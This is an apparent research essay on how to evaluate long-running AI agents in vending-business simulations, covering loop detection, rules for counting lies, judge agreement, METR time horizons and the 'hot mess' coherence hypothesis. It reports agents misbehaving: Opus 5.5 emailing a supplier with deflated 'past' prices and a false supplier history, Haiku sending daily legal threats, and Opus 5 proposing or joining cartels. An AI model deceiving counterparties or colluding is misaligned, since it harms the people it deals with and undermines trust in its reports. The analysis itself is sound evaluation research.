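Neither measure detects a repeat that is worded differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a second model checks whether three or more consecutive answers mean the same thing, and the run ends if they do. Detecting the repetition in Claude 3.5 Haiku's legal threats, which it reworded every day, would require a check like this.

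Time to correction can make an agent look better than it is. In one *AutoVend* run, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units each of a product when the warehouse held only three. After the simulator rejected all four, the agent promptly sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four requests and then the same repair. It corrected the error quickly both times but did not learn from it, so an observer should also count how often an agent repeats an error.

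A mismatch between plan and action may be only a formatting error. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes a step where the model proposed scrolling down a page in its reasoning but didn't use the required format, so the program recorded the action as "None".

An agent may fail to find the right note, or it may find the note and ignore it. These two failures are hard to tell apart. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), a model acting as judge mistook 16 of 39 failures to use a memory for failures to find one.

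Investment is easy to confuse with spending from habit. Another *AutoVend* agent, running on Kimi K3, bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of the products had not sold in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158. The sales figures gave the agent no reason to expect a return, though in the accounts the orders look like buying ahead of demand. The test for loops would probably miss them too, since each order brought in new stock.

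### Two logs side by side

In o3-mini's worst run of the first vending simulation, the model wrote at message 758 that it would use the wait_for_next_day tool to advance to the next day, but it didn't call the tool. The scaffold sent its usual reminder to continue the mission by using tools, and the model again wrote that it would take the same step. Backlund and Petersson report that it failed to call any tool for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Half of those messages were reminders, so the model wrote roughly 650 replies without calling a tool.

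Claude Opus 5.5 was writing to a new supplier on day 200 of its run when it produced the second log, which Andon Labs published. Its reasoning started from prices it had agreed with a supplier called Eby-Brown, which it put at roughly 1.2 times a benchmark value for each product. It then set its "counter prices" at about 0.95 times the benchmark. Each counter price was therefore about

0.95 / 1.2 = 0.79

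of what it had really paid. In the email, however, the agent presented these figures as roughly what its previous distributor had charged. It listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95, which implies a real price of about $0.95 / 0.79 = $1.20. Andon Labs found that every price on the list was between 0.78 and 0.80 of the true one. The email also said that the distributor had supplied the agent "for months", when it had been about three weeks.

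| Check | o3-mini | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | None if one counts tool calls, nearly everything if one compares sentences | None in the published passage |
| Time to correction | Never corrected | No error to correct |
| Plan and action | Never took the announced step | Sent the prices it had worked out, under a false description |
| Use of notes | None | Worked from real past prices |
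| Investment | None | None, since the bluff cost no money |

The standard test for loops looks for repeated tool calls, so it misses the loop in the o3-mini log, which has none. A program that compared the text of successive replies would have caught the loop within a few messages. Waiting a day was a reasonable step, since it costs only $2, and the model wasn't told in the reminder that its call had failed. But it was reminded to use its tools, and an agent able to change its approach would have tried something else long before the 650th reply.

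Opus 5.5's email is much closer to strategy. The agent applied one discount across a whole list of products and added a false history that made the list more persuasive. But this all happened in a single message, and better evidence of a long-term plan would be later emails in which the agent remembered what it had told this supplier and stuck to it.

### What counts as a lie

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5's email meets the first condition because the model's reasoning began with the real prices. The published reasoning alone would not meet the second, because it shows the model working out a counter-offer, which is not dishonest. The false description appears only in the email.

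Suppose an agent paid $1.35 for a soda in March and tells a supplier in August that it paid $1.00. If the March price has dropped out of its context window and its reasoning doesn't mention making up a figure, the rule counts this as a mistake. That seems fair to an agent that has forgotten. But the price may still be in its notes, and the rule doesn't distinguish an agent that didn't check them from one that had no way of knowing the price.

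Whether a guess counts as a lie depends on what the agent wrote beforehand. The guess is a mistake if the agent wrote "It was probably about $1.00" and a lie if it wrote "$1.00 will sound convincing." A statement with no written reasoning before it isn't counted as a lie, so this rule will miss some lies.

It may also count some mistakes as lies. For example, when Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for sodas, its context window contained both that figure and the true price of $1.35. The model was probably lying, but it could have copied the figure from the wrong list.

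The direction of an agent's errors helps to separate strategy from honest slips. Honest slips should be too high about as often as too low. If an agent makes ten separate false statements about what it pays, the chance that slips alone would make every one too low is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The prices in Opus 5.5's email count as one statement, because a single discount produced them all.

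Applying the rule also requires a record of exactly what the model could see at each step. When Andon Labs had a model review its office agents' logs in 2025, the reviewer saw one stretch of a log at a time and often couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth.

### Hard cases

An agent that keeps trying can look like one that is stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) points out that repeating an action may be useful once the situation has changed, so its detector counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state. The state consists of a few visible facts, such as location and inventory, and leaves out the step number, which changes even in a loop. For a shop, the facts might be its stock and prices. But if the shelves are empty and a delivery is three days away, a sensible agent waits three times in what looks like the same state. The state would have to include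 orders in transit for the detector to distinguish this waiting from a loop.

Haggling can also look like looping. A supplier may refuse twice and agree the third time, so a second identical request isn't necessarily wasted. A better test is whether the agent ever gives up and writes to someone else.

When an agent uses grand language, an observer can ignore everything except its tool calls. The notice that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on behalf of the laws of physics included none. *Sentry* (2026) treats an agent that keeps planning without acting as failing to make progress, just like one that is visibly stuck. But tool calls can be unproductive too, as when Haiku sent its threats as real emails, so the observer should count only actions that could affect sales, stock or costs.

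An agent's written reasoning may omit what drives an action, or give reasons that make no difference to it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked small models to read logs of failed runs and name the step that caused the failure. However they phrased the question, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of short logs, while a probe reading its internal activity found it in 47.6 per cent. The probe was trained on labelled examples, which may explain part of the gap, but the model's activity still contained information that was missing from its answers. A shop agent's explanation of an order may be incomplete in the same way.

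### How well judges agree

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read failed logs from 127 teams of agents and identified the step responsible for each failure. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

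Newer models do much better on the same logs. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 picked the right step in 50.8 per cent of short logs, which average nine steps, and 35.7 per cent of long ones, which average 29. Random guesses would be right about 11 and 3 per cent of the time, respectively. But a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, and early mistakes can be especially hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined three systems. In one, judges located 52 per cent of the errors in the last third of a log but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. The other two showed no such trend. Judges may also miss early mistakes in the vending logs, where a small misunderstanding about a delivery comes long before the letters to the FBI.

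Researchers who sort failures into types usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 80 of 100 logs and chance alone would make them agree on 50, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Judges tend to agree more when the labels are few and broad. *Sentry* has only three: invalid actions, lack of progress and unsupported reasoning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) used a more detailed list on logs from research agents, and its judges needed five rounds to reach a similar level of agreement. Failures that leave concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the final report, were easier for them to label than failures in the agent's thinking. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) attributes its low initial agreement largely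 to borderline cases. Judges can be people or models. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts judge whether agents' statements were grounded, *BenchTrace* (2026) used two models, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports how closely models matched human labels.

| Study | What was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Sentry* | Two annotators, three broad labels | 0.82 to 0.89 |
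| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Human annotators, fifth round | 0.85 |
| *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* | Best of four automated judges against human labels | 0.76 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Initial agreement on detailed labels | About 0.3 to 0.4 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four experts, on whether statements were grounded | 0.40 (a version for several judges) |
| *BenchTrace* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the type of failure in six tasks | 0.23 to 0.64 |

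These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the studies, but they suggest which checks an observer can trust. A program can count repeated calls, but deciding whether a price claim is a lie involves judging whether it is grounded, and even experts agreed only moderately on that. Time to correction is also difficult for automated judges to assess. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models struggled to tell whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

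Models can also be too lenient when judging agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which two models and human reviewers judged whether agents behaved safely in tests involving fraud and sensitive information. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, usually by being more lenient. In one case, the judge model noted that the agent had started a task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

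### Changing one thing and running it again

When several explanations fit a log, the strongest test is to run the agent again with one thing changed. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Their experts had to identify it by reading logs, but a developer who can restart the run can make the correction and see whether the run succeeds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends changing only the agent, the scaffold or the environment each time, and recording the cause as unresolved if the evidence still fits more than one explanation.

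Chen and colleagues used this method to test whether agents repeat themselves because they have lost the record of what they did. They took 300 histories from a set of programming-style tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. Nothing else differed, so the missing record must have caused the increase. Loops have other causes too, since a quarter of full runs in which the scaffold compressed the model's history repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context window.

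In another test, a program blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. An agent that revises its plans should then have tried something else, but Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about the same as the 69.8 per cent without the block.

Interventions can also test whether loops cause failure, since logs show only that runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop. The share of its runs with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Much of its looping apparently occurred because it couldn't do the task. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more from the same training, with its success rate rising from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

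For the o3-mini log, a developer could restart the run at message 758 and reword the reminder to make clear that no tool call had arrived. If the model then calls the tool, it had lacked clear feedback. If it keeps announcing that it will advance to the next day, the developer could replace its goal with "close the business today". If the same announcement still appears, the model is continuing a pattern in the text regardless of its goal.

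For Opus 5.5, the developer could add a line to the new supplier's website saying that its prices are fixed and it never negotiates, so that a false price history would gain the agent nothing. If the agent then leaves out the false prices, it was using them for their effect. If it sends them anyway, they are more likely a habit of haggling. The developer could also delete the calculation from the agent's reasoning and sample the email again to test whether the calculation mattered.

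Small effects take many reruns to detect. By the rule of thumb used earlier for vending machines, distinguishing a 20 per cent rate of lying from a 30 per cent one would take about 300 runs of each version. Sampling only the next action, as Chen and colleagues did, takes much less computation. If the scaffold saved each prompt, this method also works for a real shop, where nobody can replay a week of customers. But it can't test persistence, which requires a simulation that can restart from a saved day and continue for months.

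## Whether more capable models become coherent strategists

In early 2025 most models stopped selling long before the end of a simulated vending run. By late 2026 the best ones traded at a profit for a full simulated year. It is tempting to extend the trend and expect later models to pursue any open-ended goal as competent strategists. That forecast depends on three claims:

- Models do better on long tasks as they become more capable.
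- They do better because they keep to an aim and revise failed plans, and not because they have better scaffolds or already know the test.
- Models that are coherent when someone keeps score will also be coherent when nobody does.

The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

### Rising scores

Andon Labs plots record scores on Vending-Bench 2 against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, which rises by $822 a month. Its R² is 0.95, meaning that the line accounts for 95 per cent of the variation among those records. Both numbers sound more informative than they are. Each record is by definition higher than the last, so a line through records has to rise. Suppose the 63 models on the leaderboard were equally good and differed only by luck. The expected number of records would be

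1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/63 ≈ 4.7

and a line through those four or five points would still slope upwards. The line also leaves out newer models that earned less than their predecessors, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5.

But luck can't explain the whole rise. The margins of error on the leading scores are at most about $2,100, while Andon Labs reports that xAI's Grok models went from $35 to $10,537 in four versions. GPT-6 Sol made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese models' record scores rise by $1,047 a month and trail the Western records by about 111 days. Long-run profit has therefore grown with capability, although a new model isn't always better than the one it replaces.

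If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five years to go from GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 to the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. There is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant for that long.

### Longer tasks

METR, which tested early agents in 2023 under the name ARC Evals, measures progress on long tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. These figures measure how hard a task the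 agent can do, not how long it can work unattended.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from METR's original, smaller set of tasks. Many people ran AutoGPT with GPT-4, so a four-minute horizon fits what they saw.

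The Opus 4.6 figures are rough. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and developers have released much stronger models since.

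METR found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the times humans take to complete the tasks as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

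Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

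### How errors compound

A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so even rare mistakes could matter a lot. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

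Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that completes each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of *H* = 693 steps. If another agent's rate is 99.99 per cent, *H* rises to 6,931. A test of single steps would show little difference between the two agents, but the second can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

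The formula assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any damage. Its chance of completing the task is then

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

An agent that succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left unrepaired is 61 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

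Most mistakes in a shop, such as overpaying for an order, also lose money without ending the business. The formula fits derailment better, because some of the 2025 vending runs ended after a single wrong belief about a delivery. Newer agents still misjudge orders and suppliers, but a late delivery rarely stops them trading, which suggests that much of their progress has been in their ability to recover.

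Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the same reasoning fitted METR's early data fairly well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *T* is its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*T*)

*T* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Its 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of *T*, and its 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon was a quarter of its *T*, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

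Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes. The human results also combined people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if nobody corrected anything.

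In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

exp[−(*t*/λ)^*k*]

Here λ sets the time scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls during a task when *k* is less than 1. Estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A constant rate also fits the figures for Opus 4.6 poorly. Its 80 per cent horizon was about a fourteenth of its 50 per cent horizon, while a constant rate would make it about a third. Ord cautions that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Neither curve gives a useful estimate to an owner who needs an agent to be 99 per cent reliable.

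If a long-running agent's failure rate fell over time, an agent that had survived its first month would be safer in its second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, since the curve could fall simply because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. The agent fails on 30 per cent of all tasks in the first hour. The hard tasks drop out faster, so the failure rate among those that remain is 24 per cent in the second hour and 19 per cent in the third, even though the hourly chance of failure on each task hasn't changed.

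Comparing repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data that did this and found failure rates rising within tasks. Even that result depends on the opening steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open models, and it failed each time. When the models had to complete twice as many steps, they were less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. They added only 144 tokens for one model and accounted for about half of the effect for the other. The tasks were artificial, but a shop agent also has to pick the right figure out of a growing list of orders and prices.

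### When earlier errors cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning to see why agents fail at long stretches of simple work. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn would have had an 86 per cent chance.

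Accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes caused this, the experimenters rewrote the record of its earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, so that only length could lower accuracy, very large models lost almost no accuracy by turn 100. When they put wrong answers into the record, accuracy at turn 100 got worse as the share of wrong answers grew, and larger model size did not prevent this. A model that reads a history full of mistakes tends to make more of them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a new legal threat each day after its context window had filled with old ones.

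"Thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for successful results may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Or the models may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning rarely referred to earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

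This is one of the better explanations for why recent agents survive a year of trading when those of early 2025 often didn't, but it covers only part of what a business needs. An agent can recalculate a running total from the latest correct figure, but to run a shop it also has to remember earlier events, such as which supplier cheated last month. Even careful reasoning may lead it to the wrong conclusion if it has saved a false belief in its notes as a fact.

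### Coherence, skill or familiarity

Andon Labs gave Vending-Bench 2 a clearer scoring rule and better tools for notes and reminders than the first version had. Comparing scores across the two versions therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better scaffold. Within Vending-Bench 2, every model gets much the same tools and main instructions, so the scaffold can't explain most of the rise in scores.

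Coherence only partly explains the best models' scores. These models work steadily all year, but they also bargain for good prices, which is a separate skill. Once an agent trades every day until December, staying on task can add little more to its score, so further gains have to come from better buying and pricing.

According to Li and Shi, Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on business skills but left this training out for Opus 4.8, which earned much less in the vending simulation. The drop suggests that a good part of Opus 4.7's score came from practice at similar work, since leaving out business training would be unlikely to undo a general gain in coherence. Other changes between the models may also have contributed.

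Knowing the test itself seems to matter less. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled how the original simulation calculated sales but still finished twelfth. A stronger check is to give models a business they can't have read about. *AutoVend* did this, since all its models came out before its rules were published. Each model had 180 days and 40,000 yuan to run 20 vending machines in factories, campuses, offices, shops and housing estates, with a choice of 1,372 products. The developers based demand on six months of sales from real machines. Every visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan.

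| Manager | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 3,950 |
| Fixed rule | 211 | Not comparable | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 517 |

The rule combines textbook methods. It forecasts demand from the past 30 days, sets stock levels that balance lost sales against unsold stock, restocks once a week and tries small price changes. The models had all the information the rule uses. They also had a notebook and could search their own sales records, so any of them could have written down a similar rule and followed it. Four of the five models did worse than the rule in every run.

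GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, which is good evidence that some of the skill of recent GPT models carries over to an unfamiliar business. But it set prices poorly for the stock it held, forgoing about 30 yuan per machine per day. The other models often did one job well at the expense of another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock, but its machines had empty shelves on a quarter of their days in service. DeepSeek raised its gross profit later in the run but lost most of the gain to the costs of storage and extra visits.

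Assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, although an agent that learns from experience should earn more as it gets to know its customers. These results offer little sign of a strategy improving over time. They don't prove that the agents failed to learn, because, as *AutoVend* notes, the season and the stock had changed too.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities are less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to describe in terms of a single goal. He asked some people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence about machines, because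 people know far more about a famous scientist than about an ant and can think of more occasions when the scientist acted inconsistently.

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele and colleagues on their study of consistent and scattered errors, which uses measurements instead of opinions. Its measure, with each term added up over all the questions in a test, is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

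They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, all from 2025.

Models were less coherent when they reasoned for longer, but harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain the link. The experimenters therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent with one another than shorter attempts were, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, but this trend was noisy.

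In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's attempts vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 25 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 has an error of 0.08 and an incoherence of 75 per cent. The larger model is three times as incoherent by this measure, but an owner would be right to prefer it because its attempts vary less and it makes a fifth of the error.

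Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident than like a determined opponent. The business trials fit this only partly. One can apply the same split to the four models that did worse than the rule in *AutoVend*, taking the rule's 211,000 yuan as the target. Kimi K3 fell short by 119,000 yuan on average, with a standard deviation of 42,000, so its incoherence is

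42² / (119² + 42²) ≈ 0.11

The other three come out between 0.01 and 0.11. By this measure the agents failed in much the same way each time. (Three runs per model make the variance very uncertain, but even a threefold increase would leave most of the error as bias.)

Consistently poor results don't imply that an agent consistently pursued the wrong goal. An agent that makes hundreds of random mistakes will lose roughly the same amount in every run, because the good and bad luck average out. To tell random mistakes from a fixed bad habit, researchers would have to restart an agent many times from the same point and compare what it orders.

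Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A shop agent could draft ten versions of an order and send the average, but it could not take back orders it had already placed. The researchers think random errors will be harder to remove from agents that act in the world for this reason.

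Hägele and colleagues also separate bias that comes from imperfect training from bias in the training goal itself. If developers reward the wrong thing, better models will pursue the wrong thing more accurately, and this bias will account for most of the remaining error as other errors shrink. Something similar happened in the vending simulations, where Claude Opus 5 consistently misbehaved, proposing or joining a cartel in all six of its competitive games. Even if the hot mess hypothesis is correct, it gives an owner little protection against that kind of failure, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that badly specified goals deserve more attention.

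### Goals without a score

The business simulations all score their agents, so they can't show whether coherence carries over to goals that nobody scores. *AutoVend* lists several others from 2026. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, MerchantBench and StoreBench each simulate an online store, E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four stores that share a warehouse, and Business Arena simulates a shop that sells across borders. In all of these, an agent's score depends mainly on how much money it accumulates.

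Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and success on open-ended tasks can be slow to judge. A program can check proofs or code thousands of times a day, but it can take years to find out whether someone chose a good research question.

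Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and some call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

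These results show a gap in ability, which is not quite the same as a lack of coherence, since a model could persistently pursue a useless research idea. Hägele and colleagues came closer to measuring coherence without a score when they removed the answer options from their safety questions. With no correct answer, they could not calculate bias, so they measured only how much the replies varied in meaning. The replies again varied more as the reasoning got longer. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A person with a settled aim might phrase the answer differently each time but would usually reach the same conclusion.

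The gap may also be temporary. METR has found exponential trends in other kinds of work too, although the horizons differ widely. If judgement is improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point, models will eventually do well on open-ended tasks. Measurements at a single date can't settle this, so METR would have to repeat the new tasks on several generations of models.

A score is also not enough to make an agent do well. The agents raising money in the AI Village could count their donations, and the agent running Andon Labs' café could count its takings, yet both projects did poorly with fairly recent models. The vending simulation adds quick and reliable feedback. An agent that cuts a price sees the effect on sales the next morning, when little else about its customers has changed. In the café, it could take weeks to learn that the first visitors were not coming back, and the fall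 in sales would have several possible explanations.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing the simulation a little at a time. One group of agents would see sales figures every day, as now, and another would see them once a month. A third would have no profit target and would be asked to run a machine that neighbours were glad to have, with judges comparing the results without knowing which model produced them. If the best agents of 2026 did nearly as well with monthly figures but drifted without a target, they would depend on having a score. If they drifted even with monthly figures, the more likely problem would be slow feedback, which real business owners also have to live with.
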